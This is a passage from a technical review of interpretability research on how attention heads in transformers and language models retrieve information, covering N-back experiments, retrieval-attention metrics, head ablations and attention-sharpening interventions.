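The size of the difference in attention to the source token between matches and non-matches was a better predictor of d′, with a rank correlation of 0.62. At N = 1, every model attended more to the source token when it matched the current letter. Only 48% of models did so at N = 4, and 18% at N = 6. The rest gave a matching source token less attention than a non-matching one. In most models trained at N = 6, high attention to the source token is therefore not a sign that the model has recognised a match, even though each model has only one layer and one head.

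This is compatible with what Gong and Zhang saw in their attention maps. Over training, attention weight can concentrate on the letter N steps back in both match and non-match trials, while the model's answer depends on how the weight differs between the two types of trial. Averaging over trials hides this difference.

Gong's alternative explanation is incomplete, too. The correlation of 0.62 comes from pooling models trained with different values of N, so some of it may arise because N affects both quantities in other ways. The explanation also does not account for why attention responds to the letters differently as N grows.

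Competition between positions seems to matter in these models. When Gong replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which sets each weight independently of the others, d′ rose and the decline flattened. Restricting attention to the few positions with the highest scores had a similar effect. A third replacement, scalable softmax, did not flatten the decline. Nakanishi (2025) proposed it in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* to keep attention focused on key information as the context grows. The N-back series always has 24 letters, so the problem it was designed to fix may hardly arise in this task.

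Performance can also decline as N grows in networks without softmax attention. Gong trained several recurrent networks on the same task. An LSTM with a state of 512 numbers solved it at every N, but with 32 numbers its d′ fell from 8.2 to 1.8. The d′ of a selective state-space model, a recurrent network that adjusts what it keeps according to the input, fell from 8.2 to 2.9 even with the larger state. A decline like ChatGPT's is therefore weak evidence about what mechanism causes it.

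### Adding a second layer

A transformer with two layers and a residual stream can separate finding the letter from comparing it:

1. A head in the first layer attends to the position N steps back and copies its letter into the current position. The residual stream there now carries both letters.
2. The second layer compares the two letters directly. A feed-forward network after the first layer could also do this.

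The first step resembles what the previous-token head does in an induction circuit. It requires attention based on position alone, which was useless in the one-layer model because there was no later layer to compare the letters.

Gong proved that this solution is possible if the model can single out a given distance, which depends on how it encodes position. The table shows d′ for trained two-layer models at N = 1 to 6.

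| Position code | How it works | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | adds a trained vector for each position | 6.4 to 7.2 |
| Sinusoidal | adds a fixed wave pattern for each position | 5.4 to 5.8 |
| Rotary | rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position | 4.5 to 5.9 |
| ALiBi, or no position code | ALiBi lowers an attention score in proportion to distance | 1.3 to 1.8 |

With the first three codes, the decline disappears. Even a d′ of 4.5 means an error rate of only about 1% if misses and false alarms are equally common. One model that learned all six values of N, with a cue indicating which to use, reached a d′ of 7.7 to 7.8.

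ALiBi always biases attention towards nearer tokens, so when several positions hold the same letter, a head cannot attend more to the one N steps back than to a more recent one. This explains the failure for N greater than 1. The proof does not predict the failure at N = 1, which may have happened because the current letter, at distance 0, is nearer still.

The two-layer models have a residual stream and a second layer, which the one-layer models lack, and the proof uses both. The result does not mean that every deeper transformer learns this solution. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Gong, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a two-layer transformer with rotary codes can solve an N-back task, and that pretrained language models fail the same task. The pretrained models have more than enough layers to copy a letter and then compare it, so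 the limit of a single attention layer cannot alone explain their errors.

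## Attention and recall in larger and smaller models, 2024 to 2025

Unlike the small transformers of Gong and Zhang, a pretrained language model has to infer its task from a prompt, and it may infer the wrong one. Hu and Lewis (published online in December 2024 and in conference proceedings in 2025) checked which task each of eight pretrained models was doing. For four of the models, they also reported how much attention went to the source token.

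### The experiment

Hu and Lewis reused Gong and colleagues' 50 series of 24 letters for each N. Every trial began with instructions and a complete demonstration series with the correct answers. The test letters then came one at a time, and the model answered each in a fixed form, such as "f and k are different". The second letter in the answer is the one the model retrieved. The model's earlier answers, including mistakes, stayed in the dialogue.

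Retrieval accuracy is the share of answers that name the right letter. It is stricter than final-word accuracy, because a model that names the wrong letter can still be right that the two letters differ. The table gives retrieval accuracy for the three tiers that Hu and Lewis distinguish. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, except for GPT-3.5, whose size OpenAI has not published.

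| Tier | Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Qwen 1.5 14B | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Low | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Low | Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Low | Qwen 1.5 32B | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Middle | Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Middle | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| High | Qwen 2 72B | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| High | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

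When a model gave the right letter, it almost always judged the pair correctly, so nearly all the errors in this experiment are retrieval errors. This is partly due to the answer format, since a model that has just written both letters next to each other can easily compare them.

The lowest scores are about what a model would get by doing 1-back throughout. If the series use 20 different letters, the letters one and two steps back are the same about once in 20 turns, and a 1-back answer is then right by chance. The first answer is also right, because it is "none" under either rule. Over 24 turns, a model doing 1-back would score about 9%.

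### Which task the model is doing

To find out which rule a model was following, Hu and Lewis wrote three sets of answers to the same series, correct for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back respectively. They recorded the log probability that one model from each tier gave to the retrieved letters in each set, with and without the demonstration. The table shows which answers were most probable when the instructions asked for 2-back.

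| Model | Instructions only | Instructions and demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 1-back | 1-back |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1-back | 2-back |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2-back | 2-back |

The results for 3-back were largely similar. For the Qwen model, the demonstration raised the probability of the 2-back answers, but the 1-back answers remained more probable.

Hu and Lewis conclude that the Qwen model doesn't understand the task. The probabilities alone do not quite establish this, because a model that understood the instructions but could not find the letter two steps back might also choose the previous one. Their interactive test is stronger evidence. They gave the model series of only four letters and corrected every wrong answer, but in ten attempts it never got two series right in a row. In several answers it gave the letter one step back and, using the wording of the corrections, called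 it the letter two steps ago. A memory limit is unlikely to explain these errors, since the model had so few letters to remember.

In another version, the models had to write out the current letter, the letter one back and the letter two back before comparing them. Retrieval accuracy rose significantly, even in the lowest tier. This format describes the task in more detail, but it also makes retrieval easier, because the letter two back is always the one listed as one back in the previous answer, and the model can copy it from there. The improvement shows that the weak models could access the letters, but it could have come from either clearer instructions or easier retrieval.

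Even the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was sensitive to the prompt. When short interactive examples replaced the long demonstration, its score stayed at 0.99 on 2-back but fell from 0.93 to 0.62 on 3-back.

### Drift towards an easier task

At each turn, Hu and Lewis counted how many retrieved letters were right for 2-back and how many for 1-back, which revealed a change within the series that an average would hide. Throughout the series, Qwen 1.5 14B gave 1-back answers and Llama 3.1 70B gave 2-back answers. Gemma 2 27B started with 2-back answers, but about halfway through, its 1-back answers became more frequent. On 3-back, its correct answers led only briefly before 2-back answers overtook them.

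Hu and Lewis suspected that early mistakes were leading to later ones. To test this, they replaced Gemma 2 27B's first answers with scripted ones that followed the 1-back rule, then let the model continue. The more scripted 1-back answers there were, the more often the model continued with 1-back, despite the instructions and the demonstration. Scripted correct answers were less effective at keeping the model on the right task.

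This is good evidence that a model's own errors can change the task it performs. It also offers another explanation for the steep decline that Gong and colleagues found in ChatGPT and attributed to limited capacity. GPT-3.5 is in the middle tier of models, which Hu and Lewis describe as starting with the right task and drifting away from it. They claim only that misunderstanding and drift partly explain the poor scores.

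Drift does not explain every decline. In his 2026 experiments, Gong showed models the correct answers to all earlier letters, so they could not build on their own mistakes. The N that best fitted a model's answers differed from the instructed N in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at N = 4 or above. Performance still fell as N grew.

Llama 3.1 70B also became less accurate over longer distances, though it was apparently doing the instructed task. Its retrieval accuracy was about 75% at 8-back, 66% at 9-back and 57% at 10-back. When the prompt contained a demonstration for every N up to the one tested, accuracy rose to about 80%, 80% and 72%. For every N up to 9, the model gave the highest probability to letters at the instructed distance, and the probability fell off about equally on either side. Hu and Lewis take this pattern as a sign of true understanding. If they are right,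 the remaining errors at long distances are failures of recall.

### Mean retrieval attention

Hu and Lewis expected that a model with better recall would attend more to the source token each time it retrieved a letter. Their measure, mean retrieval attention or MRAT, averages this attention over one trial for one head:

MRAT = (1/n) Σᵢ α(i, sᵢ)

Here n is the number of retrieved letters in the trial, sᵢ is the correct source token for the i-th retrieved letter, and α(i, sᵢ) is the head's attention weight from that letter to sᵢ. Suppose a 2-back series begins k, p, f, p, r. The first two letters have no source, so there are three retrievals. The table gives invented weights for two heads.

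| Current letter | Correct source | Weight on source, head A | Weight on source, head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | k | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| p | p | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| r | f | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| MRAT | | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Head A has the higher MRAT, so its score is the maximum if these are the only heads. The average does not show that its attention to the source was weak on the last letter. MRAT also cannot show whether Head B ignores the letters altogether or always gives 0.90 to the letter one step back.

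A model has one MRAT for every combination of trial, layer and head. Qwen 2 72B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so 50 trials yield 256,000 values. Hu and Lewis reported the largest of these values for each of four models:

| Model | Maximum MRAT at 2-back | Retrieval accuracy at 2-back |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 38.95% | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 71.98% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.86% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.52% | 0.99 |

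In both families, the larger model has the higher maximum and the better recall. Hu and Lewis conclude from this that better models tend to have higher retrieval attention. The relation does not hold between families. Llama 3.1 70B names the right letter almost every time and Qwen 1.5 14B almost never does, yet Llama's maximum is less than a quarter of Qwen's. The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. Four models are too few for a correlation to mean much, but they are enough to show that the level of MRAT does not predict recall from one family to another.

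The relation between attention and recall also looks weak within the Llama family. From the 8B to the 70B model, accuracy rises from 0.14 to 0.99, while the maximum attention weight on the source token rises by less than four percentage points, from about 0.05 to about 0.09. If attention to the source token determined recall, this small increase would have to account for the entire gain in accuracy.

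An average weight of 0.09 is still far above an even share. In a 500-token dialogue, evenly spread attention would give each token 0.002, so the strongest Llama head would give the source token more than 40 times that. The low figures are therefore compatible with heads that attend selectively to the source token but give most of their weight to other tokens.

### Problems with the maximum

The maximum of a set of values tends to grow with the number of values. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads and the 8B model has 1,024. If each head in both models independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding a certain MRAT, the 8B model would have a 64% chance of containing at least one such head, and the 70B model more than 99%. This effect could explain some of the larger model's advantage in each family.

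Hu and Lewis also compared the Qwen models by counting all MRATs between 0.2 and 1, multiplying the smaller model's counts by 3.2 because it has fewer heads. Qwen 2 72B still had a much larger proportion of high values, which is better evidence of a real difference than the two maxima are. The Llama models can't be compared this way because neither has an MRAT above 0.1.

However, the two Qwen models differ in generation (1.5 and 2) as well as size, so differences in training could have improved recall and sharpened attention separately. The two Llama models are a better comparison because they belong to the same generation, but their attention differs less than that of the Qwen models.

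Weak models may also have low MRAT values because they are doing 1-back, rather than because their attention is imprecise. Qwen 1.5 14B names the letter one step back on nearly every turn, but MRAT measures attention to the letter two steps back. A head that put a weight of 0.90 on the letter the model then named could have an MRAT close to zero. An analyst could separate the two explanations by also measuring attention to the letter the model named.

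The figure for Qwen 1.5 14B is surprisingly high. The model hardly ever retrieved the right letter, but in at least one trial, one of its heads gave that letter an average of 39% of its attention. The head may have found the letter without the model using it, or the trial may have been unusual, because the figure is a maximum taken from the best trial for a single head.

### Several copies of the same letter

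The definition of MRAT refers to the correct source token, but the dialogue contains more than one copy of each letter. Suppose the series begins k, p, f and the model answers the third letter with "f and k are different". By then, k has appeared once in the prompt and once in the model's first answer, "k and none are different". Hu and Lewis do not specify which copy counts. If a head gave an attention weight of 0.80 to the copy in the answer and 0.05 to the copy in the prompt, its MRAT would be high or low depending on that choice.

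There may be even more copies of the correct letter. A model that does 1-back instead of 2-back repeats each letter in its next answer, so the second letter of its previous answer is the letter two steps back from the current one. A head that always attends to that position, perhaps to keep to the format, would attend to the correct letter every time without searching for it. If that copy counts as the source, the head would have a high MRAT in a model that cannot do the task.

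It is also unclear which position the attention was measured from. A transformer chooses each token at the position before it, so in "f and k are different" the model chooses k while processing "and". The definition refers to attention from the retrieved token to its source, which, taken literally, means attention from k after the model has chosen it. The highest MRAT in Qwen 2 72B comes from head 63 in layer 79, which is the last layer if the count starts at 0. Attention from k in the last layer can affect only the word after k. If the attention was measured from "and" instead, the same head could have supplied the letter directly. A one-step shift like this changed the results considerably in the German-to-English translation model that Kobayashi and colleagues studied.

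MRAT also averages over right and wrong answers. Hu and Lewis did not report whether attention to the source was lower on turns where a model named the wrong letter. They did not change the attention weights, and they recommend causal interventions on smaller models as a next step. Their attention results therefore bear only on the correlational claim, and only as a comparison between models.

### Possible reasons for diffuse attention in Llama

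Hu and Lewis write that the low figures for Llama puzzle them, and they call for closer examination. Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share key and value vectors, does not explain the contrast, because the large models of both families use it. The number of heads does not explain it either, because Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B both have 5,120. No published study appears to have tested any of the following explanations on the Llama models in this experiment.

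Many attention heads might each contribute a little to recall. If ten heads each give the source token a weight of 0.08 and their outputs point in the same direction, their combined contribution could match that of one head with a weight of 0.80. Gong found that removing the most important heads reduced performance less in larger models, which suggests that such sharing occurs, but he tested no Llama model. The Llama model that Bajaj and colleagues tested, however, relied on a limited group of induction heads to copy letters in order.

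Attention sinks could also lower the figures. If the strongest Llama head gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token, 0.085 is most of the remaining 0.10. Hu and Lewis did not report the lengths of the value vectors, and these would help show whether such a small weight could carry the answer.

A third possibility is that the information reaches the answer through another token, such as the marker that ends a turn. Direct attention to the source letter would then be low in the layer that supplies the answer, although a lower layer would still have to attend to it. The model might also retrieve the letter while it processes the current one, before it starts to write the answer, and MRAT would not record that attention. Xiong and colleagues report that pretrained models hold several items in entangled representations rather than directly copying the relevant one from the context. This would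 fit Llama's low direct attention but would not explain why Qwen 2 72B is so different.

One possible explanation is that Llama's heads attend to a copy of the letter that MRAT doesn't count. This is the easiest explanation to check, by adding up the attention to all copies of the source letter that belong to the correct turn.

### Results on other models

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) later compared model sizes on the N-back task. It tested six models, five of which Hu and Lewis had also tested, and averaged the results over thirty variants of the prompt. The models answered only with a symbol for match or no match, so the table gives the accuracy of that answer, not of retrieval.

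| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Here the larger model does better only in the Llama family. Qwen 2 7B beats the 72B model at every N, which is a reason to doubt that size caused the better recall in Hu and Lewis's Qwen comparison. However, to save memory, de Langis and colleagues stored models with at least 27 billion parameters at four-bit precision, which may have hurt those models' performance. Plain accuracy can also overstate recall. If a third of the letters are matches, Llama 3.1 8B did no better at 2-back and 3-back than a model that always answers "no match".

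Among the smaller models, the number of attention heads per layer was a poor predictor of N-back performance. Qwen 2 7B, with 28 heads per layer, did best, followed by Gemma 2 9B with 16 and Llama 3.1 8B with 32.

Newer models seem to do well on ordinary versions of the n-back task. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tests, including 1-back to 3-back, to nine models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B and several versions of Qwen 3. With a plain description of each task, all nine performed close to the maximum. One of them was Llama 3 8B, which is closely related to Llama 3.1 8B, the model that named the right letter in only 14% of 2-back answers in another study. The prompts and scoring differ between the studies, so the contrast is further evidence that the format of the task strongly affects performance.

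Neither de Langis and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues recorded attention weights, and no one appears to have repeated the MRAT measurement on a newer model. A newer model might make too few errors at 2-back or 3-back to compare its attention on right and wrong answers. Llama 3.1 70B already made too few at 2-back, the only distance for which Hu and Lewis reported its attention. At 10-back it named the wrong letter in about 43% of its answers, so they would have had plenty of errors to examine.

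## Where a head looks and what it passes on, 2025 to 2026

The source token in the N-back task is a single letter, but an answer drawn from a long document usually depends on a whole passage, which the model may paraphrase or reason from. Wu and colleagues' retrieval score misses heads that retrieve information this way, because it counts only literal copies. From 2025, researchers chose heads by other criteria and tested them by silencing them, changing their attention or using them to train the model. These interventions alter different parts of the model, so they support different claims about attention.

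### Heads chosen by the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, score a head by how much attention the question gives to the passage that answers it:

score of head h = (1/|q|) Σᵢ Σⱼ αₕ(i, j)

Here i runs over the |q| tokens of the question, j runs over the tokens of the relevant passage, and αₕ(i, j) is the head's attention weight from i to j. If a question has two tokens, and a head's attention weights to the passage total 0.30 from one and 0.50 from the other, its score is the average, 0.40. Zhang and colleagues average the scores over a sample of questions and keep the 16 highest-scoring heads, or 32 in a 70-billion-parameter model. The score does not depend on what the model then writes, so a head can score well even when the answer is wrong.

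In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 copying heads. In an experiment that removed whole heads, losing the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while losing the 32 copying heads did much less damage.

For their main results, Zhang and colleagues left the model unchanged and only read its attention weights. They ranked passages by the attention they received from the selected heads, after subtracting the attention each passage received when the question was "N/A". The table shows how well different sets of 16 heads in Llama 3.1 8B ranked passages. BEIR is a collection of search tasks, scored here from 0 to 100 by how high the relevant passages rank. LongMemEval tests the long-term memory of chat assistants, and its column gives the percentage of relevant passages found.

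| Heads used for ranking | BEIR | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 37.5 | 59.8 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 73.2 |
| Copying heads | 43.4 | 81.5 |
| Query-focused heads | 47.5 | 85.6 |

On BEIR, most of the improvement over copying heads came from the new formula, which still reached 46.8 when applied to the old needle test instead of realistic questions. When the passages were in the order of an ordinary keyword search, the query-focused heads scored 49.7, compared with 46.3 for RankGPT, which prompts the model to write out a ranking. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, RankGPT scored higher (51.9 against 50.1) but needed more than 200 calls to the model.

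Zhang and colleagues also used the ranking to shorten the input. In the CLIPPER test, a model checks claims about a whole book. The table shows accuracy when the model gets the full book and when it gets only the five top-ranked chapters.

| Model | Relevant chapters in the top five | Accuracy, full book | Accuracy, top five chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.6% | 25.2% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.2% | 63.9% | 74.1% |

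The small model's heads found the right chapters almost as reliably as the large model's, but the small model judged the claims far less accurately. Zhang and colleagues suspect that generation limits small models more than retrieval does. The large model's gain shows that its attention had located useful material that the model did not fully use when given the whole book. The gain does not show that stronger attention would have helped, because the experiment changed the text rather than the strength of attention.

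### Pointing and writing

A head can attend to the right place and still pass on little of what the model needs. Kobayashi and colleagues had measured the length of each contribution, but length does not show what the contribution contains. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the content in vision-language models, which process images as sequences of tokens alongside text.

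In their task, five or six photographs appear among unrelated passages of text. The model has to choose the caption that describes, for example, the photograph containing a zebra. All four captions mention a zebra, so the model must find the right photograph. Park and colleagues scored every head at the last mention of "zebra" in two ways:

pointer score of image i = Σⱼ α(p, j), for all tokens j in image i

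writer score of image i = cos(F o, G eᵢ)

In the pointer score, p is the position of "zebra". In the writer score, o is the weighted sum of the head's value vectors, and eᵢ is the average of the model's own vectors for image i. Park and colleagues trained the linear maps F and G for each head to bring its output close to the right image. A good pointer head gives the target image the most attention, and a good writer head's output can be used to identify the target.

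The four main models each had 1,152 heads. The best pointer head in each ranked the target first in 87% to 92% of cases, compared with 18% by chance. The best writer heads picked the target out of 1,200 images in 47% to 60% of cases. In each model, only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 of both the pointer and writer rankings. Two unrelated rankings would share about 9, so the criteria are related but far from interchangeable. Even among heads that pointed about equally well, those near the top of the writer ranking identified the target about four times as often as those near the bottom.

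The pointer scores only approximate the attention weights the model uses, because Park and colleagues calculated them from queries and keys as they left the learned matrices. A high writer score shows that a trained map can recover the image from the head's output, but not that later layers use this information.

To test whether the model used these heads, they switched to questions such as "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?" They set the outputs of selected heads to zero from the mention of the sofa to the end of the question, which removes each head's whole contribution, not just its attention weights. The table shows how much more accuracy LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an additional model, lost from this than from removing random heads. With two images, the intact model was right 76.1% of the time.

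| Heads removed | 5 heads | 30 heads |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 12.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Pointer list only | 1.1 points | 13.2 points |
| Writer list only | 0.3 points | 1.7 points |

In the four main models, removing heads on both lists also did the most consistent damage. Removing writer-only heads had about the same effect as removing random ones. The effect of removing pointer-only heads varied between models, and in InternVL3.5-8B it sometimes did as much damage as removing heads on both lists, or more.

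Park and colleagues conclude that the important retrieval heads both point (look at the relevant tokens) and write (pass on information from them). Their comparison of these shared heads with pointer-only heads is somewhat biased toward this conclusion, because the shared heads were also better pointers. In InternVL3.5-8B, the first five shared heads removed ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 as pointers, while the first five pointer-only heads removed ranked 5, 6, 12, 13 and 15. Comparing shared and pointer-only heads with equal pointer scores would show whether the shared heads matter more because they write or because they point better.

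Attending most to the right image did not guarantee a correct answer. With ten images, a single head gave the target image the most attention in 79% to 84% of cases, but the models answered only 66% to 68% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. After finding the image with the sofa, a model must still recognise whether that image contains a bottle.

### Blocking attention to the evidence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, applied the query-focused score to long inputs that mix text and images. They then masked the top 5% of heads, 58 in all, in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B by setting all of each head's attention weights to zero. Although this changes only the weights directly, it removes the head's entire output, because that output is a sum of value vectors multiplied by the weights.

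| Heads masked | Accuracy at finding an image |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| 58 random heads | 35.7% |
| 58 random heads from the same layers | 22.8% |
| 58 selected heads | 0.0% |

Masking random heads from the same layers caused a 32-point drop, compared with 55 points for the selected heads. Much of the damage was therefore not specific to the selected heads. The difference was clearer on questions about long documents, where accuracy fell from 48.2% to 5.7% with the selected heads masked and to 32.2% with random heads masked.

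In a more precise test, Li and colleagues blocked only the attention from the question and answer tokens to the evidence, so the heads could still attend to everything else. Accuracy at finding a text passage fell from 100% to 20.6%, and accuracy at finding an image fell from 55% to 0%. This is good evidence that the model needs these attention connections. Li and colleagues do not report blocking the same connections in random heads, which would show how specific the effect is. The test also does not show that low attention to the evidence causes errors in an intact model, because it removed that attention entirely.

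Masking did more damage when applied both while the model read the input and while it wrote the answer than when applied only during writing. Some retrieval therefore happens before the answer begins, and measuring attention only while the model writes can miss it.

### Finding records and counting them

Counting requires a model to find several source passages and combine them. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models how many records of a certain kind were scattered through a long text. Some models answered immediately, while others first listed the records in written reasoning. Even in texts of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy for immediate answers across twelve groups of models fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty.

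For immediate answers, Shan and colleagues looked for heads that attend to many records at once:

broad retrieval score = M e^H / N

M is the total attention weight on the N records, and H is the entropy of its division among them. The term e^H is the effective number of records attended to. If a head spreads a total weight of 0.6 evenly over eight of ten records, its score is 0.6 × 8/10 = 0.48. When a model lists the records, the corresponding measure is the attention weight on the next record just before the model writes it.

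They ablated whole heads, with random heads from the same layers as a control:

| Heads ablated and effect measured | Qwen3-8B | Random control | Gemma 4 E4B | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad heads: average change in the count, relative to the true number | 54.5% | 4.0% | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Targeted heads: rise in failures to list the next record | 60 points | 10 points | 80 points | 6.7 points |

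The broad heads are important for counting, and they attend to most of the records. With two to ten records in the text, their effective coverage averaged about 80% in both models, so the errors cannot simply mean that these heads overlook most of the records. Shan and colleagues found that the information at the records was hard to separate. In Qwen3-8B, a simple classifier reading that information could tell how many records had appeared so far in only 46% of cases, compared with 98% when it read the model's written list. They suggest that attending to many such records at once accumulates noise.

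The written list can also replace the original records as the source of the answer. Once a list was complete, Shan and colleagues kept its text fixed and set the model's internal representations of the original records to zero. Accuracy stayed at 97% in Qwen and 70% in Gemma. When they instead removed the representations of the list, accuracy fell to 1% in Qwen and 15% in Gemma. Although this experiment targeted stored representations rather than particular heads, it shows that low attention to the original text at the final answer doesn't necessarily mean that retrieval failed, since the model may have retrieved the information earlier and written it down.

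### Raising attention while the model writes

In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve recall by changing the attention weights. They began with a task in which a model follows a path through a list of connections. As the list grew, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The query-focused heads still ranked the right connection in the top 5% at most steps, but the total attention on it fell sharply, which is roughly what softmax dispersion would produce. However, the top 5% of a list of 1,000 connections includes 50 candidates.

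Their method, DySCO, repeats three steps for every token the model writes:

1. It averages the attention weights of the query-focused heads.
2. It selects the tokens that together receive most of this attention, usually 95% or 97.5%, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens.
3. It adds log β, where β is greater than 1, to the scores of the selected tokens in every head of the model.

Adding log β before the softmax multiplies a token's share by β before the shares are rescaled to sum to 1. If the selected tokens have a total weight w in some head, their new weight is

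βw / (βw + 1 − w)

With β = 2, a weight of 0.10 becomes about 0.18. DySCO starts after the model has processed the input, so it doesn't change the input's value vectors. It therefore tests the attention weights much more directly than silencing a head does.

The table gives accuracy on the path task in percent. Uniform sharpening lowers the temperature of the softmax for all tokens, without selecting any.

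| Model and input length | Unchanged | Uniform sharpening | DySCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 4,000 tokens | 57 | 59 | 65 |
| Qwen3-8B, 16,000 tokens | 19 | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B, 4,000 tokens | 80 | 82 | 79 |
| Qwen3-32B, 16,000 tokens | 32 | 40 | 46 |
| Qwen3-32B, 32,000 tokens | 21 | 19 | 33 |

DySCO also helped with realistic texts. For inputs of 128,000 tokens, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 6.7 points on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long documents, and by 3.5 points on CLIPPER. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 46 to 52 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. Qwen3-8B also gained 3.5 points on MRCR, which requires finding one conversation among many similar ones, but Ye and colleagues had used MRCR to choose the method's settings.

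The gain depends more on the retrieval heads in some tasks than in others. On the 16,000-token path task, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 19% to 33% when query-focused heads selected the tokens, but only to 20% when random heads did. On LongBench v2 with 64,000 tokens, query-focused heads raised accuracy from 43.4% to 51.2% and random heads raised it to 47.0%, so nearly half of that gain did not require heads that specialise in retrieval.

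These results support the claim that raising attention to relevant tokens can improve recall. They are weaker evidence that too little attention caused the original errors, because the extra attention might compensate for a weakness in a later layer. That evidence would be stronger if DySCO mainly corrected errors in which attention to the source had been low. Qwen3-8B still failed two thirds of the time on the path task with 16,000 tokens, so raising attention in this way was not enough to solve most of those problems.

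### Training against answers from a damaged model

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used retrieval heads to produce training data. Their method, RetMask, generates two answers to each prompt, one from the intact model and one from a copy whose retrieval heads contribute nothing. They found these heads with Wu and colleagues' copying score. The model then trains to prefer the intact model's answer, a, to the damaged model's answer, b:

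loss = −log σ(c [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

Here π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, c is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of a relative to b.

Ma and Okazaki tested the trained models on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's scores on 128,000-token inputs for each source of rejected answers.

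| Source of rejected answers | Average | Citing sources | Re-ranking | Synthetic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.40 | 3.09 | 13.73 | 95.13 |
| Retrieval heads silenced | 48.68 | 5.25 | 18.16 | 95.44 |
| Other heads silenced | 47.19 | 3.45 | 11.38 | 96.69 |
| A smaller model | 47.53 | 4.22 | 13.44 | 94.19 |

Silencing retrieval heads gave the best average and a clear advantage in citation and re-ranking. It hardly improved synthetic recall, the task most like the needle test, where silencing other heads did better. Other models gained less. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 44.73 to 45.62 at the same length, but it reached 45.86 when Ma and Okazaki silenced heads chosen at random. In two versions of Olmo 3 7B, scores at 64,000 tokens rose by about half a point. Ma and Okazaki report that models gained more if their retrieval scores were concentrated in fewer heads.

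RetMask silences whole heads to create training data, then trains the model on complete answers. This training can change where the heads attend, what they pass on, how later layers use it, or how the model phrases an answer. The gains suggest that retrieval heads help with long-text tasks, but they are not evidence that attention weights caused the earlier errors.

### Why a head attends where it does

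An attention map shows the result of matching queries with keys, without the reasons for the match. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic took up this problem in *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions* (2025). Such tracing is possible because the residual stream is a sum of parts and the query and key are linear functions of it, if one leaves aside normalisation and position codes applied inside the head. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the parts at the current position, and y₁, y₂ and so on are those at an earlier one, then

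score = Σₐ Σᵦ (W_Q xₐ) · (W_K yᵦ) / √d

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. Each term measures how much one pair of parts contributed to the match. Suppose a head in an N-back task gives a lure a higher score than the source token, and each residual stream has one part for the letter and one for the position. The numbers are invented, and all other pairs contribute nothing.

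| Earlier token | Letter with letter | Position with position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source token, different letter | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lure, same letter | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

If these are the only two tokens, the lure gets a weight of about 0.82. In the breakdown, this is due to the matching letter, since position alone favoured the source token. A head whose position term favoured the wrong distance could produce the same attention map. Gong separates content and position terms in one-layer models, which is a simple version of this analysis.

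In a deeper model, the parts of an attention score may come from lower layers. For an induction head, tracing the score back would reveal the previous-token head, which the induction head's attention map doesn't show. An experimenter could test this explanation by removing the previous-token head's contribution to the key and checking whether the attention moves elsewhere.

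## Interference between remembered items, 2025 to 2026

Recall can fail even when attention has found the source token. On the interference account, content from other items mixes with the source token's content and corrupts the decision. The idea comes from psychology. Gong cites theories of human memory in which items in working memory remain available but compete when used.

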